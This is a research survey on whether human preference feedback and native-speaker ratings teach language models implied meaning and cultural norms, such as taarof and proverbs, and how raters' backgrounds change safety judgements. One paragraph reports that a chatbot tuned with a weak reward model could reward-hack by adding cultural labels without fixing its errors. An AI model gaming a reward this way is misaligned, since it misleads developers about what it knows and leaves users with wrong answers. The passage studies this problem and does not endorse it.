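Feedback can correct a misreading only if the rater notices the error and a better reply is among the options. The rater's judgement must then still affect the result when it is combined with other raters' judgements, and the model must apply the correction to messages that no rater saw. How likely each condition is to hold depends on the error. The table applies these conditions to the Tamil hostess who tells departing guests to "wet your hands and go", meaning that they should stay and eat.

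| Condition | Knowledge gap: the model doesn't know the phrase | Inference error: it knows the phrase but takes "go" literally | Norm error: it understands but refuses too bluntly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater notices | Only if the rater knows the phrase | Only if the rater also considers the scene | Only if the rater knows the hostess's etiquette |
| A good reply is among the options | Unlikely, because the model has to guess | Likely in some samples | Likely, because most models can write a gentler refusal |
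| The judgement survives pooling | If enough raters know the phrase | If raters interpret the hint alike | Least certain, because groups may want opposite replies |
| The lesson carries over | Poorly, because one phrase reveals little about the next | Possibly well, because attention to the scene helps with many remarks | Only where the model can tell which etiquette applies |

These entries are inferred from how the method works, not measured. They suggest that feedback is best suited to inference errors and to norm errors that raters agree on. It is a poor way to teach vocabulary, which a model can get more directly from more text or a search tool.

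Raters can find misreadings hard to notice. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their raters had not written the prompts and could misjudge what a user intended. The raters also couldn't see where a customer would use the reply. The researchers told them to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, which may have removed some of the hints and slang that most needed attention.

Developers can make feedback clearer by asking for preferences between interpretations instead of whole replies. Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, built such pairs from questions and indirect answers. In one example, someone asks "Can you make a cake?" and gets the reply "Can birds fly?", which means "obviously yes". The preferred interpretation explains the rhetorical question and answers "yes", while the rejected one reasons badly and answers "no", so the preference depends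 on meaning rather than politeness.

Small models trained with such explanations also did better than models trained only on "yes" and "no" labels when tested on kinds of pragmatic question left out of the training. Lessons about interpretation can therefore carry over to some extent. But GPT-4o-mini wrote the good explanations and a linguist wrote templates for the bad ones, while a rater who only picks the better of two replies provides no explanation.

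### Who rated InstructGPT's replies

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They chose candidates who agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which replies were better. For legal reasons, the researchers could not select by demographic group, so they asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

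Nineteen of the contractors answered a survey about themselves. Among the nationalities they gave, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with seven other countries at 5% each. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree.

Few of these raters were American, but their task gave them limited room to apply their own customs. More than 96% of the training data was in English, and most of the prompts they worked with came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room. They also selected raters who agreed with them, which may have excluded candidates whose judgements differed for cultural reasons. A Bangladeshi contractor was therefore largely applying OpenAI's idea of a good reply, which included some attention to culture. For the final evaluations, OpenAI instructed raters that "football"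 shouldn't mean American football and that a reply should answer the question the user meant to ask.

The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Most comparisons had only one rater, to save money, so the data could not be used to identify the prompts people disagreed about. Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. Reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters inside it.

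InstructGPT had therefore not simply learned the quirks of a few individuals. But the new raters came from the same two companies, so the test is weak evidence of how people elsewhere would judge the replies. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average preference was always the right target. They suggested that when a text particularly affects a minority group, raters from that group might deserve more weight.

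### What developers disclose now

Public documents on current models contain much less about paid raters. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report released with the model, Anthropic says it uses workers from data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The section on these workers doesn't include their number, countries or languages.

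The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data, chats from users who press a feedback button or otherwise permit their use, and data from employees' use of internal models. It does not describe the raters. It mentions languages from English and Chinese to Basque and Breton, but only for the training data as a whole, so readers can't tell which languages the human feedback covers.

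Other developers have been slow to publish such summaries. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Open Future complained that OpenAI and Google had released major models with only very brief descriptions of their training data. OpenAI has since issued a *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026). In *GPAI Training Transparency*, AIAL found existing summaries vague and incomplete, and could find none for 46 models. The trade publication PYMNTS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic named only broad categories, such as "human-generated training data", in their first filings under another disclosure law.

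OpenAI has published more about the members of the public it consults. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on contested subjects and ranked four replies to each prompt. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. Participants could explain their choices in their native language, but they had to be able to read English, which excluded many of the people whose customs a model is most likely to misread.

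OpenAI used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI describes it as a shared framework for training and evaluation. A participant's choice therefore reaches the model as part of a general rule, if it passes the company's internal review. A rule may apply to new cases better than a single rating does, but OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later work. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier experiment by Anthropic and others, also gathered principles from the public and trained a model on them.

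The OpenAI participants also wrote and rated criteria for a good reply. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) kept about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts, then condensed them to about four per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes requests to give relevant Islamic context and to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it. The condensed list includes neither. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed lists often reflect the dominant views among participants.

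They also turned the criteria into scores and compared these with people's rankings of new replies. The scores predicted an individual's choice between two replies a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but they matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs.

### AI judges in place of human raters

Developers also use models to judge replies. In the original Constitutional AI, Anthropic trained a model to criticise and revise its own replies using a list of principles. An AI system then chose the more harmless replies, and those choices replaced all human feedback on harmlessness. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the company's newer constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible replies, that can help train later versions of Claude.

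An AI judge can compare far more replies than people can, and it may cover more languages and customs than any one rater. But it may also make the same mistakes as the chatbot, since models from different developers often failed the same questions in Singh and colleagues' test. If the judge interprets "I'll try" as a promise, it will prefer the reply that adds the guest to the dinner count, and training will reinforce the error.

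In its work on the Model Spec, OpenAI compared two ways of turning participants' views into rules, one led by a researcher and one run by a reasoning model. In one conversation, the researcher-led method identified that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this. OpenAI adds that the researcher-led method will not work well as the number of participants grows.

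## Does preference tuning make models better at understanding what people mean?

Models usually score higher on tests of implied meaning after preference tuning, although some of the rise may come from better-written answers. Ratings from native speakers help small models follow local customs, but they have done little to help models understand proverbs and slang they have not learned. Ordinary preference data may also teach a model to guess at an unclear message instead of asking what it means.

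### Ordinary preference data

If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the reply means no. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 exchanges like this one. They ended each exchange once with "which means no" and once with "which means yes", and a model passed if it gave the correct version the higher probability. These probabilities weren't available for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so those models had to answer yes or no instead. Guessing scores 50%, and people averaged 86%.

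Base models, which have only been pretrained, scored between 51% and 61%. BlenderBot, a model fine-tuned on conversations, scored 53%. Models fine-tuned on standard language tasks, with one instruction for each task, scored at most 61%. The OpenAI models, whose training included a separate instruction for each example, scored between 71% and 82%, and GPT-4 scored highest. A model from the company Cohere with the same kind of training scored only 60%. With five worked examples, its score rose to 75%, compared with 65% for Cohere's base model.

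Ruis and colleagues concluded that success depended on the type of fine-tuning. Their results can't show how much human ratings contributed, because OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained these models.

Yu and colleagues tested 22 open models, mostly from families whose developers had released a version after each training stage. Each question gives two replies that mean the same thing but have different social effects. For example, a colleague asks on a Friday whether someone is going to the gym. One reply is "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?", while the other admits to slacking off lately. The model has to explain what the speaker intends and why someone might choose that reply over the other.

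GPT-4o wrote the replies and reference explanations, and three of the researchers kept the 650 of 1,298 pairs that they all approved. Presenting each pair in both orders gave 1,300 items. GPT-4.1 scored the models' explanations out of ten against the references. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, and models trained with DPO generally scored 8 or more.

GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from different stages of the same model. The table shows how often it preferred the one from the later stage.

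| Model | Fine-tuned over base | DPO over fine-tuned | DPO over base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 80% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72% | 77% | 90% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43% | 92% | 86% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 68% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 68% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61% | 90% | 89% |

OLMo-2-32B is the exception. Supervised fine-tuning worsened its explanations more often than it improved them, and only DPO produced a clear gain. Yu and colleagues do not explain why. All the fine-tuned versions came from one research institute, AI2, so another developer's methods might give a different pattern.

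These comparisons may measure style as well as understanding. A base model hasn't been trained to write helpful explanations, so it may recognise the sarcasm about the gym but explain it in a rambling paragraph. A tuned model writes more like GPT-4o, whose explanations served as the standard, and the judge, GPT-4.1, is also an OpenAI model. Two trained people rated a sample of the explanations, and their scores largely agreed with the judge's. A quirk of GPT-4.1 is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but people can also mistake fluent writing for insight.

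Writing style has less effect on scores in a yes-or-no test. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with the fingerprints question, base versions of OLMo-2 scored between 71% and 76%, while the much larger GPT-3 had scored 58% in the original study. Better pretraining had therefore brought base models to about the level of most of OpenAI's tuned models in 2022. But they report this test only for base models. Scores for the DPO versions would have helped show how much of DPO's lead comes from understanding.

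GPT-4.1 gave a reason for each explanation it chose. The most common reason was that the explanation went beyond the literal words to identify the speaker's goal. After DPO, GPT-4.1 more often cited attention to social roles and politeness. To the extent that the scores reflect understanding, DPO reduces inference errors. The scores are not evidence about norm errors, because a model can describe politeness accurately and still write a rude reply.

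### Guessing instead of asking

A good listener also notices when a message is unclear. People check their understanding by asking what someone meant, asking for more detail, or saying "I see". *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared how often people and models do this. The researchers took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and charity appeals, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each turn by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser. The model's turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human turns to contain one of these checks. In the emotional support conversations, it never asked for clarification.

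To see whether preference tuning contributes, the researchers fine-tuned an open model, Mistral 7B, and then trained it further with DPO. The table shows the results for emotional support. Agreement measures how closely the model matched the human supporter in when it used a check, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| | People: share of turns | Fine-tuned: share of turns | After DPO: share of turns | Fine-tuned: agreement | After DPO: agreement |
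|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Acknowledgements | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.10 |

After DPO, the model asked fewer follow-up questions, but it acknowledged the user more often and asked slightly more clarifying questions. Its agreement with people about when to use these checks fell in all three rows. Each fall is small compared with its margin of error. The stronger evidence is that agreement kept declining over ten versions of the model saved during DPO.

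Shaikh and colleagues found a similar decline in Llama models trained on human ratings. After DPO, those models checked 12% less often, and their agreement with people fell by 42.5%. Reinforcement learning reduced agreement almost as much, so the problem is not limited to DPO.

The preference data may explain why tuned models ask fewer questions. In UltraFeedback, the AI-rated collection used to train Mistral, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. Training on these pairs makes questions less likely. Some of the rejected replies may have had other faults, but raters also have good reason to dislike questions. They usually judge one reply at a time and never see the next turn, which is when a question becomes useful.

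Raters who compare single replies can undervalue a question that would reveal cultural context. Suppose a user sends a picture of a clock and asks "Should I gift this?" One reply calls it a thoughtful present, and the other asks who it is for. Most raters would see the first as a complete answer and the second as an evasion. The user might have answered that the clock was for a grandmother in Taipei, which would matter because giving clocks is taboo in Chinese-speaking communities, but the raters judge the replies before the user can respond.

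Getting a model to ask more questions is easier than getting it to ask them at the right time. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to check its understanding, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of turns, 50% more often than people did. Its agreement with people on follow-ups rose from 0.12 to 0.26, but it asked few clarifying questions, and those matched people's no better than chance.

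Chatbots also rarely ask clarifying questions in real conversations. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs from two chat services that ran on OpenAI models. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45%. Users corrected the chatbot in 18% of their turns and reworded a request in another 5%. One correction tended to lead to more.

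For comparison, the researchers used conversations in which a person played the assistant. These human assistants asked for clarification no more often than the chatbots did, yet users corrected them in only 3% of turns. Their tasks were simpler, so they may have had less to clarify. They gave too much in only 5% of their turns.

Shaikh and colleagues built a test of 1,740 opening messages from the logs, some of which call for a question in reply. Models up to OpenAI's o3-mini got 96% right when no question was needed and 2% when one was. The standard is strict, because it counts a direct answer to "What causes tailbone pain?" as a failure, though many people would be happy with a list of causes. Still, "I need to remove a heart" could come from a surgeon, a web designer or a card player, and a model that assumes one of these is guessing.

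Llama-3.1-8B's score on the whole test rose to 54%, more than twice the average for unaided models, when a separate program flagged which messages needed a question. The model could therefore write suitable questions but did not do so unprompted. The study did not compare models before and after preference tuning, so it cannot show that tuning caused the problem. But cultural knowledge cannot replace asking when the user has left out something essential, and ordinary preference data seem to discourage asking.

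### Training on explanations

Sravanthi and colleagues trained three small models to decide whether indirect answers such as "Can birds fly?" meant yes or no. They trained some versions only on the correct labels and others also on explanations of the reasoning. The table shows average F1 scores out of 100.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.5 | 70.9 | 69.6 |
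| Fine-tuning, labels only | 44.8 | 71.4 | 82.2 |
| DPO, labels only | 67.9 | 80.8 | 88.5 |
| Fine-tuning, with explanations | 82.3 | 78.4 | 93.3 |
| DPO, with explanations | 81.9 | 82.1 | 84.2 |

With labels alone, DPO beat fine-tuning for every model. With explanations, fine-tuning did slightly better for Llama and much better for Gemma. Adding explanations lowered Gemma's DPO score by four points. Sravanthi and colleagues suggest that Gemma had not been through DPO before. They also cite research showing that DPO pushes a model away from rejected text more strongly than towards preferred text. Explanations may therefore be more useful as examples to copy than as the preferred text in a comparison.

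GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in two of the three test sets and much of the training data, so those two sets closely resemble the training data. On the remaining set, fine-tuning with explanations still raised Gemma from 67 to 91. Llama-3.1-70B, which is 35 times as large, scored 94 without any special training.

The skill carried over unevenly to other tasks. On three sets of questions that mostly involved figurative language, Gemma averaged 59.0 before training, 62.3 after fine-tuning with explanations and 58.8 after DPO with explanations. On the fingerprint-style exchanges, fine-tuning with explanations raised its score from 61 to 76, but the training data included new answers to many of the same questions.

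These gains are good evidence that training can repair inference errors, though some errors remained. In 29% of the best model's wrong answers, the explanation was correct but the verdict did not follow from it. In one example, someone asked about weekend plans replied, "I have a number of things to do this weekend". The model's explanation was that the speaker was busy, but it still answered that there were no big plans. The exchanges are in everyday English, and the explanations mostly spell out conclusions that follow from common knowledge. The study did not test whether the method works for hints that depend on a particular culture.

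### Ratings from native speakers

In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about culture in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, along with about 31,700 replies rated by native speakers. Many of the questions came from existing collections, which had few about social norms and everyday life, so native speakers studying abroad wrote 646 more. They drew on online posts about culture shock, since people often notice their own customs only after leaving home.

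Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters scored nine models' replies from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. Another nine people checked a sample and largely agreed with them. Only one of these checkers spoke Arabic, so the two Arab raters and one checker represent a culture that covers some twenty countries.

The researchers trained four small models with DPO, pairing the highest-rated reply to each question with the lowest-rated one. They then tested the models on 150 new questions per culture. GPT-4o scored the replies against a human reference answer, and its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with native raters' scores. The table shows the average scores before and after training.

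| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All twelve averages rose, but only by about 0.4 points on average. Llama's gain in Chinese was more than twice that. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before native ratings can help it. Mistral's results fit this conclusion, since it started low and hardly improved. But Llama also started low in Chinese and gained more than either of the stronger models, which fits the conclusion less well.

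Gains were smallest for the questions about language, proverbs and slang:

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 4.72 → 5.17 | 3.28 → 3.57 | 2.33 → 2.93 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.03 → 3.69 | 2.07 → 2.36 | 1.97 → 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.37 → 7.53 | 2.84 → 3.35 | 2.37 → 1.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.43 → 2.20 | 1.34 → 1.40 | 1.20 → 1.23 |

The mean gain here was less than 0.2 points, and three of the twelve scores fell. Scores rose by almost 0.6 points on questions about everyday life that locals take for granted, and by almost 0.4 on questions about social norms. Each score in the second table comes from only 30 questions, so some of the changes are probably due to chance. The overall difference is what one would expect if ratings cannot teach a model proverbs that it has not already learned.

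Raters are also less likely to know the proverbs themselves. Native speakers said they could answer 87 to 100% of the questions about social norms and everyday life without looking anything up. For questions about language, proverbs and slang, the figure was 56% in Chinese, 23% in Japanese and 20% in Arabic.

Training on more text in the language filled these gaps much more than training on ratings did. Guo and colleagues also tested Swallow, a set of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models that other developers had trained further on Japanese. The table shows their average scores on all the Japanese questions and on those about language, proverbs and slang.

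| | Llama: all | Llama: language | Gemma: all | Gemma: language | Mistral: all | Mistral: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.63 | 1.97 | 5.09 | 2.33 | 2.34 | 1.20 |
| With native ratings | 3.11 | 1.67 | 5.28 | 2.93 | 2.35 | 1.23 |
| With Japanese training | 5.69 | 4.63 | 6.51 | 5.10 | 3.41 | 2.00 |
| With both | 6.01 | 5.40 | 6.61 | 5.50 | 3.81 | 2.53 |

Japanese training raised Llama's score on language questions from 1.97 to 4.63. Native ratings then added almost 0.8 points, although the same ratings had slightly lowered the original model's score. Swallow's training included instructions as well as plain text, so the text may not account for the whole improvement. Still, this comparison is the study's best evidence that ratings alone cannot supply missing knowledge but can help a model use knowledge it has acquired.

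Part of the benefit may have come from preference tuning in general. Guo and colleagues also trained models on translated versions of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that does not focus on culture. In Arabic, Llama scored 3.88 with the translated data and 3.87 with the native ratings. In Chinese, Llama scored 4.16 with the translated data and 4.89 with the native ratings, but Qwen scored about the same with both. Training on comparisons between replies also mattered. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the culture questions and answers alone, six of the twelve scores barely changed and the other six fell by more than half a point. Gemma's score in Japanese dropped from 5.09 to 3.49.

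### Persian taarof

At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time," and the passenger should insist on paying. This is an example of taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people decline offers at first, insist on giving, and play down compliments. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses 450 role-play scenarios to test whether models can take part in it. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof. In the rest it would be out of place, as when an employee offers the CEO a traditional tea from home and a refusal could seem disrespectful.

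None of the five models responded suitably to more than 42% of the English-language scenarios that called for taarof. Native Persian speakers managed 82%, people of Iranian heritage 60% and people with no Iranian background 42%. When directness was appropriate, the models responded suitably 76 to 93% of the time.

Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 37% to 69% and GPT-4o's by 33 points. The English versions already specified that the scene was in Iran, and translation adds no facts about the custom. The models must therefore have learned more about taarof than they used in English, which suggests that many of the failures were inference or norm errors.

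The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B on 345 scenarios and tested it on another 105. The training replies came from the five models and from GPT-4, which wrote suitable and unsuitable replies that the researchers filtered by hand. The table shows the percentage of suitable replies on the test scenarios.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37 | 63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59 | 78 |
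| DPO | 79 | 70 |

DPO more than doubled the model's score in scenarios where taarof was expected, bringing it close to the native speakers' level. The model also did slightly better where taarof was out of place, which suggests it had not simply learned to turn down every offer, although only 27 scenarios tested this.

In one scenario, an opponent praises a footballer for scoring the winning goal. Before training, the model thanked the opponent and added that the footballer's team had deserved to win. After training, it called the win a team effort and praised the other side.

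Twelve examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the model's score from 37% to 58%, about as much as supervised fine-tuning did. Gohari Sadr and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had some knowledge of taarof. But the examples also show the model what to do, so the improvement from Persian prompts is better evidence that it had knowledge it wasn't using.

The study doesn't show how well the training generalizes. Similar rules, such as giving the better seat to a senior person, recur in different scenarios, so the model may have seen the rule for a test question during training. Each test also ends after one reply, while real taarof takes several rounds and requires knowing when to stop insisting. GPT-4 judged the replies, though it agreed with human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50.

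It is also unclear which kind of error DPO corrected. A model that accepts the free ride may have taken the driver's offer literally (an inference error), or it may have recognised the ritual but answered as an American passenger would (a norm error). The test counts both as the same failure. DPO probably reduced both, which was possible because Iranians agree fairly well about what taarof requires.

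Raters without that background would not have made the same correction. A rater in Ohio would be satisfied with "That's very kind, thank you so much!", even though that reply would disappoint the driver. An automatic classifier labelled 84% of the untrained Llama's replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 42% suited the occasion.

Raters who only mark replies right or wrong can also reward the wrong reason. In one scenario, a woman offers to pay for dinner, and taarof requires her friend to insist on paying. GPT-4o insisted, but its stated reason was that men customarily pay. The scenario didn't specify the friend's gender, and taarof applies to women as well. A rater who approved the reply because it insisted would also be encouraging the stereotype.

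### Do reward models recognise a fitting reply?

If a reward model learns the wrong pattern from native speakers' choices, reinforcement learning will train the chatbot to follow it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 8,576 prompts from ten cultures, each prompt with one good reply and three bad ones. The prompts cover everyday knowledge, values, safety, and language, including idioms.

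The best judge, the general-purpose model Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5% accuracy, just ahead of GPT-4.1, while the best purpose-built reward model averaged 73.0%. Random choice would be right 25% of the time. Judges did well on safety and worst on values, and they did better in languages with more training text.

The researchers made most of the bad replies by giving a model information about the wrong custom, so the test mainly measures whether a judge knows the facts and gives little evidence about tact. Scores on the test do seem to predict results. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the same chatbot with 17 different reward models, those that scored higher generally produced chatbots that did better on cultural questions, while scores on a translated general-purpose test had almost no predictive value.

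A judge can get a high score and still have poor judgement, so the researchers also edited the replies. A reply's score should change a lot when the custom it describes is changed, but very little when the reply is reworded, translated or stripped of the culture's name. Only the three strongest of the ten judges behaved this way. The other seven changed their scores more for the superficial edits than for the change of custom.

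Zhang and colleagues warn that a chatbot tuned with one of the weaker judges could learn to raise its score without doing the task better, which is known as reward hacking. For example, it could earn a higher reward by adding "in Chinese culture" to its reply than by correcting a mistake about clocks. Its answers would then look more culturally aware, but it would still have the same knowledge gaps and make the same inference errors.

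To try to correct this, they trained judges to write out what a good reply in that culture would need before choosing one, and rewarded them for correct choices and useful criteria. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, this raised a small Qwen judge's score from 62.6% to 78.8%, above that of the far larger Qwen3-235B. The trained judges' choices also depended more on the custom itself and less on the wording. But when the researchers retrained a rival judge of the same size on comparable data, its score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the training examples, which included the native speakers' ratings from *CARE*, and only about three points from the new method.

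## Do people from different backgrounds find the same reply offensive?

Raters from different countries and ethnic groups judge the same text differently on average. Most of these differences are small, and people within a group differ from one another much more than the groups do. A developer who wants varied ratings therefore needs many people from each group, because one or two cannot represent the rest.

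### Many ratings of one conversation

Most rating projects collect only three to five judgements of each item, which is too few to show whether two groups disagree. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected far more per item, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For one part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States each judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latino and White). They later dropped 19 for careless work, leaving 104. For the other part, raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each.

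The American raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a reply counted as unsafe if any answer was "yes". "Unsafe" is broader than "offensive" because it also covers bad medical advice and promoting a brand.

In one conversation, a user writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 of the 104 raters called the reply unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. At those rates, a majority of a five-person panel would call the reply unsafe about 84% of the time if all five raters were Black and about 25% of the time if all five were White. A project with five raters per item could easily get either verdict, and its staff would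 have no way of knowing that ethnicity had affected it.

Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate disagreement, so it isn't typical. Even with about two dozen people in each group, the 34-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 27 points.

A varied crowd can also be more lenient than specialists. Aroyo and colleagues found that the crowd's majority verdict differed from that of Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations. In nearly all of these, the experts called the reply unsafe and the crowd called it safe.

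### Ethnicity, gender and age together

Homan and colleagues analysed both parts of the dataset together: 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 judgements. They used multilevel models, which in simplified form treat each judgement as a sum:

rating = baseline + this rater's strictness + this conversation's severity + effects of the rater's traits + error

Each rater judged hundreds of conversations, so without the second term, the ratings of a few very strict people could look like strong evidence about a whole ethnic group.

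The effect of gender depended on ethnicity. Among White and South Asian raters, women called replies unsafe more often than men did, while among East Asian raters, women did so less often. The statistical model estimates that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a reply unsafe. Comparing all women with all men would partly hide these differences because they run in opposite directions.

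In Homan and colleagues' simpler model, which leaves out combinations of factors, South Asian raters had about three times White raters' odds of rating a conversation less safe, and East Asian raters had about half. This suggests that ethnicity mattered on its own, but Homan and colleagues conclude that it mattered only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the conversation. When a model includes combinations, its figure for ethnicity alone describes only a reference group, such as men with a college education, so a small figure does not rule out an overall difference.

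The models also did not include the rater's country, although many raters in the first two rounds of data collection lived in India. Some of the apparent South Asian effect may therefore be a difference between India and the United States.

For the ten Indigenous raters, the smallest group, the estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by only 11 percentage points. Indigenous raters without a college education also appeared about three times as likely as comparable White raters to rate a conversation unsafe, but the plausible range runs from 0.8 to 15.7 times, and ten Indigenous raters are too few to settle the question.

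Age had a clearer effect. The paper describes its direction inconsistently, but the estimates show that older raters gave fewer unsafe ratings.

### The same text in different countries

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 35 English social media comments on a scale from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). At least three people from every region rated each comment.

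Average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere", which includes China (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain, and the differences remained when the researchers allowed for age, gender or social status. But a study of this size can detect very small differences. The highest and lowest averages were 0.39 points apart, less than a third of the typical spread of individual ratings.

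Davani and colleagues argue that calling something offensive is a moral judgement, so they also gave participants a questionnaire about their values. Two moral concerns, Care (not hurting others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), partly accounted for the regional differences. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care, on a five-point scale, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, compared with 0.05 points for Purity. A country's average on these values had no clear effect. Two people in the same country with different moral concerns may therefore disagree about a comment for the same reason that people in different regions do, though the survey cannot prove that the values cause the ratings.

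Individual differences accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Where people lived therefore explained only about a twelfth of the differences between raters. The rest of the variation in ratings came from the comments themselves or was unexplained.

*DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, 2025) found a far larger gap in a much smaller study. Three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India judged 1,095 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. An earlier project had already labelled these exchanges, using native English speakers for some categories and mostly software for others. The table shows the percentage labelled unsafe.

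| Problem with the chatbot's reply | Main source of original labels | Original labels | Nigerian and Indian raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that only a professional should give | Software | 36 | 81 |
| Agreeing with a toxic remark | Software | 49 | 80 |
| Ignoring a risk | People | 49 | 89 |
| Biased opinion | People | 44 | 99 |
| Insulting the user | People | 55 | 96 |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because an exchange counted as unsafe if only three of the six new raters said so. Under a stricter rule, which required a majority of the Nigerians and a majority of the Indians to choose "unsafe", 73% of the exchanges still counted as unsafe, compared with 46% in the original project. Labelling by software isn't the main explanation either, since the gap is just as wide in the categories that people had labelled.

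The raters' written reasons suggest they applied a different standard. They often objected when a chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudice, even if its own words were polite. One Nigerian rater complained, "The bot should have educated the user." In another exchange, a user asks who else is human but does not deserve the right to life, and the chatbot replies, "Pregnant women according to anti abortion advocates." The original label was "safe", presumably because the reply is sarcasm aimed at those advocates. All six new raters called it unsafe, and only one mentioned the sarcasm.

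However, nationality may not be the cause. The same researchers trained all six volunteers one by one, which could have given the Nigerians and Indians a shared standard that the original raters lacked. Two thirds of the volunteers also lived outside their country of birth. The three Nigerians agreed with one another only slightly (0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), compared with 0.42 for the three Indians, so we can't infer a Nigerian view of chatbot safety from their ratings.

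### Eight datasets compared

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) checked whether culture still matters once age, gender and ethnicity are known. Of 1,062 candidate studies, only eight reported raters' demographic traits as well as where they came from. DICES and Davani and colleagues' data were among them. The researchers assigned each rater to a cultural zone, such as Latin America, using a map of countries based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll.

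In six of the eight datasets, adding cultural zone predicted ratings better than demographic traits alone. On average, it accounted for a further 4.6% of the differences between raters, but the median across the eight datasets was under 3%. The average depends heavily on one dataset, about AI-generated images, where the figure was 18.5% and raters from each culture had judged different images.

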